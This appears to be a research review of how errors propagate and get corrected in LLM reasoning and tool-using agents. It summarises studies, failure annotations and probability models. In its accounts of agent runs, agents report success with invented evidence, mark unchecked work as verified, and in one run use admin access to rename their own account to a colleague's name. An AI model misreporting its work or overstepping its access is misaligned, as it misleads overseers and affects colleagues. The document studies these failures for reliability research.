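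These figures overstate the difference somewhat. If a model corrects its own mistake during the reasoning, the chain ends correctly and is excluded from the calculation. The remaining chains contain the mistakes the model failed to catch, usually on problems it finds hard, whereas the planted mistakes were spread across all the problems, including easy ones.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors in 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the failures in each response. About half of the models were reasoning models, and the others were instruct models, which developers train to follow instructions without a long chain of reasoning. Among responses with at least one labelled failure, the recovery rate is the share that still ended in the right answer.

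| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (specialist knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |
| VisualPuzzles (puzzles in images) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (specialist knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |

On mathematics, a reasoning model reached the right answer after a detected failure more than twice as often as an instruct model, but it still ended with a wrong answer in most such cases. On MathVista and MMMU, the reasoning models did better overall mainly because they had fewer failures.

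On LogiQA2, the instruct models did better than the reasoning models in both recovery and overall accuracy (58.4% against 54.1%). Nyandwi and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. The instruct models skipped steps in 34.2% of responses, against 20.3% for the reasoning models, and this often worked because quickly recognizing an argument's form helps answer the questions.

The definition of a failure makes these rates hard to interpret as recovery in the strict sense, which requires the model to detect an error and remove its effects. A skipped step counts as a failure, so a shortcut that works counts as a recovery. Lucky guesses, meaning right answers with wrong reasoning, also count as failures, so each one raises the recovery rate by definition. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer when it labelled each response, which may have made it search wrong responses more thoroughly for failures.

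Evidence on explicit correction is more direct. Among responses with a detected failure, the model was right 39 percentage points more often when it revised an earlier step. Some of that gap could reflect easier questions, so the team also had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. On the same problem, the reasoning version was right 27 points more often in attempts that contained a correction, but no more often in attempts that expressed uncertainty. This weakens the case that doubt itself improves accuracy, at least for natural errors. Writing "Wait" may help when the model then revises something, and is otherwise only a sign that it is struggling.

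### Learning to correct errors

If planted errors were a good substitute for natural ones, developers could easily teach recovery by training models on examples that contain a mistake and its correction. A similar method works for self-driving cars. A program trained only on good driving doesn't learn how to recover when it drifts towards the edge of the lane, so engineers shift the camera view during training and teach the program to steer back.

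Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to train three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to correct their own errors when multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Four fifths of the training examples contained no errors. The rest contained one to four, each followed by a statement that the model had made a mistake and then the correct step. The researchers trained the models to write the statement and the correction but not the error itself.

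Training on planted errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points compared with training on correct examples only. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third. The models had learned to catch planted errors but mostly missed natural ones. To test them on natural errors, Wu and colleagues took solutions from versions of the same models trained only on correct examples, cut each one off just after its first error, and had the models trained on planted errors continue.

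| Model and task | Recognised planted errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, the share of errors that Qwen2.5 corrected fell from 99% to 40%. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time.

Unrealistic planted errors probably don't explain the poor recognition, at least in multiplication. The team took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and ran the program that made the planted errors 10,000 times on each solution. The program reproduced the exact wrong step at least once for 95% to 99% of them. The difficulty of checking doesn't explain it either, because recognition also fell sharply in Sudoku, where a move is much easier to check than to find.

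The remaining difference between planted and natural errors is whether the model is prone to making them itself. A planted error is usually in a step that the model would have got right, so recalculating the step gives a different result and reveals the error. A natural error is in a step that the model got wrong, and recalculating it may give the same wrong result. The repeated mistakes fit this explanation, as does Tsui's finding that small models corrected few of their own errors even when the text containing them appeared in a user's message.

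Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own errors, has succeeded where training on planted errors failed. They did not train any models with reinforcement learning, so its advantage is an inference from their finding that training on planted errors failed. Their models were also very small.

Imitation teaches at least the outward form of correction. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model from before reinforcement learning. The version trained on examples of long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, while the version trained on ordinary instruction examples did so in 1.0%. R1-distilled models, which also learned by imitation, recovered well from single planted steps. Neither result shows how often imitation helps a model escape an error that it would make again.

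### Measuring recovery from natural errors

An experimenter could measure this by taking a chain in which a model made an error and having the model continue it many times from just before the error, which gives k, and from just after it, which gives P. Both rates would come from the same problem and the same earlier reasoning, so the problem's difficulty would not distort the comparison. Wu and colleagues ran the continuations from just after the error, but none of the five studies ran both sets.

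The main obstacle to studying unplanted mistakes is locating them. Yang and colleagues decided against studying them because wrong points in a long chain of reasoning are hard to detect and even to define. A program can find them in arithmetic, as Wu and colleagues' program did, but in most other work someone has to judge each step. Yang and colleagues also could not plant thoughts in OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their evidence covers only open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

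## Early errors in agents that use tools

An agent that uses tools can check its earlier output against the results they return, whereas a model reviewing its own reasoning can check it only against its own text. These results can contradict a mistake the agent made many steps earlier. For example, a test may fail, a web page may show a different date, or a command may return an error because a folder doesn't exist. The agent can recover only if it treats the result as evidence that its earlier output was wrong.

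### A message to the wrong colleague

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traces one such mistake through a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent, which ran on Amazon's Nova Pro model, had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's account in the company chat, and it used the user administration page to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex.

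The agent guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches but didn't find the repository. It then opened a private conversation with one colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote a message addressed to another, Alex Turner. It reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex to reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. It had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

The agent could have caught both mistakes from its screen, where the user list showed two people called Alex Turner and the conversation header showed Mike Chen's name. Once the agent believed that it had asked Alex, waiting was a reasonable next step, much as multiplying by 8.40 was for the agent that misread the invoice. Restoring the agent's context to an earlier point wouldn't have fixed everything, because the account would have kept its new name in the chat system.

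### Where the errors entered

Wang and colleagues looked for similar chains of events in 95 other failed runs. Eighty-eight came from Who&When, a collection in which teams of agents answer questions by searching the web, reading files and writing programs. The other seven came from MAD, a collection of runs by several multi-agent systems. Because the agents worked in teams, they read each other's mistakes as well as their own.

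A separate instance of the model Claude read each run from start to finish and filled in a 38-field form. It recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, the evidence against it, any attempt to fix it, and the safeguards that could have caught it.

In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, a gap of 67% of the run's length. That gap isn't informative on its own, because the protocol counts a failure as visible only when the agents give their final answer or the run ends.

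The most common error, in 42% of runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, the agent made something up, by asserting a fact it had never looked up, claiming a check it had never done, or passing a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool that then reported success. Agents misread or dropped a tool result in 11% of runs. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first error was in a plan or a belief, and in 74 the agent reused the faulty information.

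People labelled the decisive mistake in each Who&When run, the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude tried to identify this step without seeing the labels, and its choice was within one step of the label in 52 of 88 runs. In 37 runs it chose an earlier step than the labelled one, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on.

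### Evidence the agents had and did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), some message or tool result contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already present when the agent made the error. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs and failed to act on it in 60 (88%). In 41 of those 60, they had the evidence in their input and never mentioned it, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

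An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed all of the wrong information, and only four removed part of it. An agent stuck in a loop typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop came back in a different form.

No recorded error was completely repaired, largely because the protocol counts only errors that led to the final failure. If an agent had fully removed an error, Claude would have recorded a different one. This seems to have happened in the sample. In 11 runs, Claude chose an error that came later than the step people had labelled decisive. In most of these, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and then failed because of another one.

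The finding about unused evidence isn't true by definition in the same way, but failed runs can't show how often agents notice such evidence and go on to succeed.

### Which safeguards could have reached the error

For each run, Claude also judged which kinds of safeguard could have detected the error and acted on it, and which was the most direct. It could name several.

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was most direct |
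|---|---|---|
| An independent model that judges the work | 70 | 11 |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| A rule that stops or escalates a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Rules that check each action | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |

Recording sources was most often the direct safeguard because so many errors were invented claims, which a system would reject if it refused to store claims without a source. An independent judge could have caught the most errors, assuming it read the evidence the agents had ignored.

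Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and Wang and colleagues expect a restored agent to repeat the error. In the remaining four, the error had spread to information the agents shared. The estimate for the 56 runs may be too pessimistic, because a model chooses its words partly at random and might plan better the second time. But a saved state helps only if something detects the error and triggers the restoration.

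These are judgements about what might have happened. Wang and colleagues didn't run any agent with a safeguard in place, so the table can help researchers choose which safeguards to test, but it doesn't show how well they work.

The annotations are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude chose a later step than people had, but they report no wider human check of its records and say they wouldn't be surprised if such a check changed some of the error-type labels. Claude rated its own confidence as high in only 38 cases. The runs weren't a random sample, and the team excluded seven that were too long to read in one pass.

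A text search that didn't rely on Claude's judgement also found that in 26 of the 58 Who&When runs that used a hand-built team of agents, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and ended the run. In 25 of those, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The filter may therefore have contributed as much to some failures in the sample as the agents' earlier mistakes did.

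### Coding runs that failed and runs that succeeded

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,794 runs in which coding agents worked through a computer's command line, including 610 successful runs for comparison. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 89 tasks with each of three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels. They agreed closely, but both had started from the same draft.

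In the failed runs, the decisive error was marked at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never got back on course at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The decisive error and the point of no return are both labels applied in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues place the point of no return at the step after which a run didn't recover, but they note that recovery might still have been possible. The median gap between the decisive error and that point was one step, but in 239 runs it was more than ten.

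In one run, an agent using GPT-5 tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder. It saw no error message until step 23, when it tried to commit its work and learned that it wasn't in a repository.

An agent using Gemini misread a useful error message while trying to create a shared folder. It ran a command to create the folder and a second command, set to run only if the first succeeded, to create a user group. The computer returned an error because it couldn't find "sudo", a program for running commands with administrator rights. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and created one somewhere else. But the error came from the second command, so the folder already existed.

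Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to agents that ignored, forgot or misinterpreted information they could have used. The largest group of these, 30.7% of all decisive errors, were assumptions that the agent never checked, as in both examples. In only 8.5%, the agent misread a result or continued despite evidence against its assumption. A lack of knowledge or skill caused another 32.8%.

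After the point of no return, only 18% of the failed runs stopped quickly. In 24%, the agent detected a problem but kept repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 more steps. In other runs, it repeated the same approach or ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with invented evidence. Most of these inventions were a response to a failure that had already happened, since 84% began at or after the point of no return.

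Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, or about 433 runs. Another 1,184 runs failed, so agents recovered in roughly 27% of the runs that contained an error.

Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears that agents fail by ignoring what their tools return. Part of it comes from how Zhao and colleagues counted responses, since they included only those made before the point of no return. In a failed run, the agent often had only a step or two before that point, whereas in a successful run it had until the end. It isn't possible to tell from the study how much of the gap this explains.

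### The chance of an error after an error

Neither study measures the conditional error probability, so a run that gets steadily worse could reflect either earlier errors causing later ones or a series of separate mistakes.

In Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Each decision is simple, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Using its results, Wang and colleagues report that every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. These failures didn't coincide with the context filling up, so running out of context is an unlikely explanation. The pattern is consistent with error propagation but doesn't establish it.

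An older result comes closer to measuring the effect of early errors. SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent, used GPT-4 to edit program files. According to Wang and colleagues, the original paper reported that its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after one failed edit.

These figures give a lower bound on the degree of dependence, a. If 22.2% of edits failed at the first attempt (a base error probability k of 0.222) and 57.2% of those later succeeded, the total success rate is 77.8% + 22.2% × 57.2%, or about 90.5%. An edit that never succeeds also fails on the second attempt, so if the agent always tried again, at least 42.8% of second attempts failed. The degree of dependence is then at least (0.428 − 0.222)/(1 − 0.222), or 0.26, which is between THERP's moderate and high levels.

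### How hard tasks imitate error propagation

The same figure could arise without any propagation. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of an error at each step, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, and that errors within each task are independent. Across all the tasks, the agent gets the first step wrong 27.5% of the time. Ten out of eleven of those failures happen on hard tasks, so after a first-step error the agent gets the second step wrong 45.9% of the time. A researcher who pooled the runs would calculate a = 0.25.

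Researchers who try to predict which runs will fail often score their predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Published predictors often score between 0.85 and 0.94.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses no information from individual runs can assign a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second.

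Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, a failure on the hard task gets a higher score than a success on the easy one. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie. In the last pair, the failure on the easy task gets a lower score than the success on the hard task. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each task it is 0.5, because the predictor gives every run of a task the same score.

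The effect was even stronger in real data. In the collections of repeated runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared were runs of different tasks or different models. For 80,036 runs of SWE-agent with Llama models, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks.

This problem also affects the comparison of successful and failed coding runs. Each model attempted each task only once with each agent program, so the agents in the failed runs may have responded to fewer signs of error because their tasks were harder, which may have made those signs harder to interpret.

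### Repeated runs of the same task

One solution is to run the same model on the same task several times and compare its successes with its failures, which keeps task difficulty constant. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this, early warning signs almost disappeared. On 67,074 runs of the coding model Qwen3-Coder, predictors given the first 2 to 20 turns scored between 0.494 and 0.501, no better than guessing. For the Llama models, the score rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty, though many runs had ended by then.

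An early error may decide a run's outcome without being recognisable at the time, so weak early prediction does not necessarily conflict with the finding that decisive errors come early. The predictors use features such as message length, repetition, words associated with errors, and the variety of tools in use, and an agent that has misread an invoice can look normal by all of these measures. Probes of a model's internal activity also gave only weak early signals. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of runs and judge whether each run had passed the point of no return. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it caught at most 28.8% of the failures, usually no earlier than the point of no return.

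Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used repeated runs to study how mistakes accumulate. In the data, from the Toolathlon benchmark, 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools for calendars, online shops, databases and other software. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. For each task, Lee identified the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family, and counted a call to any other tool as off the path.

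If the previous call was off the path, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it than the baseline of 18.1%. The estimate uses 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and compares calls within the same run, so differences in overall difficulty between tasks don't explain the increase. If the baseline is the rate after a call on the path, a is 0.227/(1 − 0.181), or about 0.28.

An off-path call isn't necessarily an error. A successful run may use an unusual tool, and the effect was almost as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7). Consecutive calls also aren't always separate decisions. An agent that chooses a web browser where most runs used a search tool may make five browser calls in a row, and each of the last four would count as a repeat of the first. After a tool failed, agents retried it about 47% of the time, and every retry of an off-path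 tool is also off-path. The value of 0.28 therefore describes how strongly agents tend to stick with a kind of tool, and the dependence between errors could be much lower or higher.

Lee also found that agents used a similar mix of tools in the first half of successful and failed runs. The difference became statistically significant only 75% of the way through. He concludes that agents drift off course gradually and that a single early mistake doesn't decide the outcome.

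The evidence for gradual drift is weaker than it looks. The measure uses only the names of tools, so an agent that opens the right file and misreads it still counts as on the path. The difference was nearly the same at the halfway point (0.012) as at 75% (0.015), although only the later one was statistically significant. An agent may also try unusual tools because it has already gone wrong, in which case the late difference would be a result of failure. Lee's data are compatible with an early misunderstanding that affects the choice of tools only much later.

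### Changing one thing and rerunning

Repeated runs hold the task constant, but an agent may still make two errors in a row because it has reached a hard part of the task. Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured difference between runs could make an agent both stay on the path and succeed.

To rule this out, the experimenter has to decide which runs contain the error. Sinha and colleagues did this in the running-sum task by planting wrong totals in the model's history. Doing the same for an agent with tools requires copying the files and other programs as well as the context, or the copies won't start from the same situation. Lee proposes copying Toolathlon runs at the 75% point, letting one copy continue and steering the other back towards the usual tools, but leaves the experiment to later work.

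Several groups have introduced faults to study whether agents notice them, and Wang and colleagues summarise their results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) altered what tools returned to agents. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. In CUA-Recovery, a 2026 benchmark, researchers placed agents that operate a desktop computer in 2,250 situations where something had already gone wrong, and the agents were aware of the error at most 44% of the time. Task difficulty can't explain why agents miss faults that experimenters introduced, but these faults came from outside the agent. An agent may be even less likely to question a wrong value it produced itself, as the small models were with their own natural errors, or it may still have the source open and be able to check.

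## How step errors add up over a long run

Experiments that change one step show what a single error does, but a long run gives an agent hundreds of chances to make one. In the simplest forecast, an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and the task needs every step to be right, so the chance of completing N steps is p^N. That chance drops below one half at 69 steps if p is 99%, and at 693 steps if p is 99.9%.

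### Tokens and decisions

If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is fully correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this calculation in 2023 to argue against models that generate text one token at a time.

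Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, reply that errors don't fall evenly across tokens. On their account, only 5–10% of tokens are "key", meaning that they depend on distant parts of the context. The rest become almost certain once enough text has accumulated. They replace the single error rate with two, one for the m key tokens and a much lower one for the others:

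P(correct) = (1 − e_key)^m × (1 − e_other)^(n − m)

If 50 of the 1,000 tokens are key, each with an error rate of 0.1%, and the others never fail, the answer is correct about 95% of the time.

The improvement in that example comes from a lower total number of errors. If the 1,000 tokens instead contained one error on average, as in LeCun's version, and errors fell only on the 50 key tokens, each key token would fail 2% of the time. The answer would then be correct 36% of the time, about the same as before. Moving the errors onto a few tokens doesn't help by itself. It helps if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume. If key tokens stayed at a fixed 5–10% of the text, accuracy would still decline exponentially with length.

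In their reply, they re-examined results that other researchers cite as evidence of exponential decline, and report that accuracy fell mainly with features of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, not with the number of tokens. They accept that reliability is still hard to achieve when the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. This is often the case for agents. For example, an agent that reconciles 200 invoices has to read 200 prices.

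LeCun's argument also assumes that a model can never undo an error. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models often can, at least when the errors are planted.

### What the first error can cost

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed the opposite extreme for programs that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert would have reached. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that never came up in training, like the self-driving car that has drifted to the edge of its lane. In the worst case, the program then gets every remaining step wrong.

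The number of errors can grow with the square of a run's length. A mistake at the first of N steps can make all N steps wrong, a mistake at the second can make N − 1 wrong, and so on. If each step has a probability ε of introducing a mistake, the expected total can reach about εN²/2 wrong steps. Ross and Bagnell's upper bound on the extra errors is εN².

If the error rate per step, ε, is 0.1% and errors are independent, an agent makes an average of 0.1 errors in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. In the worst case, where every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the averages are 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the run nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If the agent always recovers within five steps, each mistake leads to at most five wrong steps, and the total again grows in proportion to the run's length.

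The bound applies to the number of wrong steps. If an agent's error rate after a correct history stays fixed at 0.1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 90.5% whether or not errors propagate, because propagation begins only after the first error. Propagation therefore adds errors only to runs that already have one.

### Two effects of dependence

Researchers usually measure an agent's error rate over all its steps, including those that follow an error. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time by this measure. Under THERP's high-dependence model, the second step fails 55% of the time after a failure and 5% of the time after a success.

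| Outcome | Independent steps | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps fail | 1% | 5.5% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 9% |
| Both succeed | 81% | 85.5% |

Each step fails 10% of the time in both columns. Dependence only concentrates the failures in fewer runs, as in Swain and Guttmann's example with three actions.

Suppose an agent takes two steps, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the second step checks the first, and the task fails only when both fail, high dependence between the steps raises the task's failure rate from 1% to 5.5%. If both steps must succeed, as when an agent copies a price and then a quantity, high dependence lowers the failure rate from 19% to 14.5%.

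Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the general formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, which runs from −1 to 1. If both steps have a success rate of 0.9 and ρ is 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, the same as under high dependence. When two steps fail equally often, the degree of dependence a equals the correlation.

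The success rates of single steps can't by themselves determine the success rate of a run. For example, two steps might depend on the same coin flip. If both succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, and so does the whole task, although multiplying the two rates gives only 25%. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the task never does.

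The chance that every step in a run of any length succeeds is exactly the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, times the chance that the third succeeds given that both earlier ones did, and so on. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates gives too low a figure if later steps succeed more often when all earlier steps have succeeded than they do overall. For example, if each of 100 steps fails 1% of the time, multiplying the overall success rates gives 37%, but the exact chance is 60% with high dependence between neighbouring steps.

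Lin and colleagues also bound the error of the simple product, using the correlation between success at each step and having made no earlier errors. The bound is most useful for short runs. In a typical case with 20 steps, it exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative once these correlations reach about 0.13.

One study measured the dependence between step errors in two settings. In chains of linked questions, errors had a small positive correlation in one of four conditions, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. On ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, where each step acts on the result of earlier ones, the correlation was positive for both models tested. For all but the shortest runs, multiplying the per-step success rates underestimated the chance of finishing without an error.

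These calculations all assume that an agent can never repair a failed step. The assumption no longer holds when an agent can retry a failed command, and dependence between steps then causes a different kind of harm.

### The claim that correlated errors make long tasks exponentially worse

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about tasks in which every step must succeed. They argue that if steps fail at rate ε and errors are positively correlated, the chance of failing a task of T steps is at least proportional to ε × e^(ρT), "exponentially worse than the independent case". They conclude that reducing the correlation should take priority over reducing ε alone.

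The formula can't be right for long tasks, because the expression grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1. The derivation in the paper's appendix gives a different formula, an upper limit on the chance that every step succeeds:

exp(−εT − c × T(T − 1)/2)

where c is the covariance between the failures of any two steps. The two-step example tests it. There ε is 0.1 and c is 0.055 − 0.01 = 0.045, so the formula says that both steps succeed at most 78.3% of the time. The true figure is 85.5%.

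Khanal and colleagues show that correlation makes the number of failed steps vary more from run to run. If the average number of failures stays the same, more runs have many failures and, in this example, more have none. Khanal and colleagues instead infer that fewer runs have no failures.

Their experiment is more informative than the formula. They gave ten openly available models three attempts at each of 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Average success on a single attempt was 76.3% for tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% for 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% for 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% for longer tasks.

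To test whether success rates fell unusually fast, they assumed that a long task (30 minutes to 2 hours) amounts to about four short ones, so a model's success rate on long tasks should be its rate on short tasks raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, the predicted rate was 33.0% and the actual rate was 22.2%, which they report as evidence of correlated errors. The same calculation for all ten models shows a different pattern.

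| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
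| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, though mostly by small amounts. Even Qwen3 30B's shortfall is uncertain, because the 95% margin on its short-task success rate runs from 67.2% to 84.4%, which puts the prediction anywhere between 20% and 51%. At medium length, where the prediction is the square of the short-task rate, six of the ten models did worse than predicted. Mistral Nemo had the largest shortfall, with 28.6% predicted and 12.1% observed.

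A clear shortfall wouldn't establish error propagation either, because longer tasks may also be harder at each step. One short task was to fix a single indexing mistake in a program, while a long one was to add login checks to four parts of a web application. Khanal and colleagues also found that runs on longer tasks more often ended before finishing even the first part, which they count as a "direct fingerprint" of correlated errors. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. But these runs are at least as likely to have ended early because the first part was harder. The team's software also stopped runs that repeated the same tool call three times within six steps or read more than 120,000 tokens, and long tasks have more opportunity to hit those limits.

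A better version of their argument starts from the agent they describe, which makes a wrong guess and persists in it instead of recovering. If a task tolerates errors that the agent repairs in time, this persistence greatly lowers the chance of success.

### How much recovery changes

A model with three states (clean, contaminated and failed) shows the size of the effect. A run starts clean. At each step, a clean run has probability q of becoming contaminated, meaning that it contains an error the agent hasn't removed. A contaminated run has, at each step, probability b of failing permanently and probability r of returning to clean.

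With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, the table gives the share of runs that haven't failed after 100 steps.

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Runs that survive 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 31% |
| 0.10 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 77% |

With an error rate q of 0.03 per step and no recovery, about 5% of runs are still clean at step 100, and another 6% are contaminated but haven't failed yet. Adding a 5% chance of recovery per step raises the share of runs that haven't failed from about 11% to 31%. Halving q to 0.015, with no recovery, also raises it to 31%.

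The constant recovery rate is the least realistic part of the model. In the failures Wang and colleagues annotated, the faulty information typically passed through five stages before the failure became visible, which suggests that some errors become harder to remove as other work comes to depend on them. A model also recovers less often from errors it is prone to make than from slips it would normally catch. A few errors with r close to zero could then cause most of the failures, even if r is high on average.

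In the model, the hazard (the chance that a run fails at a given point if it hasn't failed before) also changes during the run. It is zero at the first step, because every run starts clean. With no recovery, it rises to 1.1% after ten steps and 2.8% after a hundred, as more of the surviving runs become contaminated. With r = 0.25, it levels off at about 0.46% within ten steps. In Liu and colleagues' recurrence, every earlier error adds to the chance of the next, so the step error rate keeps rising. Measuring the hazard over the course of real tasks might therefore show how errors accumulate.

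### A half-life for agents

Most of the data for such a measurement come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take on each task and fits a curve of a model's success rate against that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which, according to the curve, it succeeds half the time. METR's 2025 study used 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning.

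Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a person would need. The agent's success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and its half-life is its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

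Ord's proposal also predicts horizons for other success rates. An agent's 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He also plotted exponential curves over METR's charts and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have one more parameter, but he didn't run a formal test.

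Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weaker than the first, because a constant hazard could also result from steady recovery. In the three-state model, an agent that recovers from a quarter of its errors at each step has a nearly constant hazard after the first few steps.

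People's success fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would imply about 6%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the data pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard. He noted that mixing easy and hard tasks could have the same effect for agents.

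### Declining hazards

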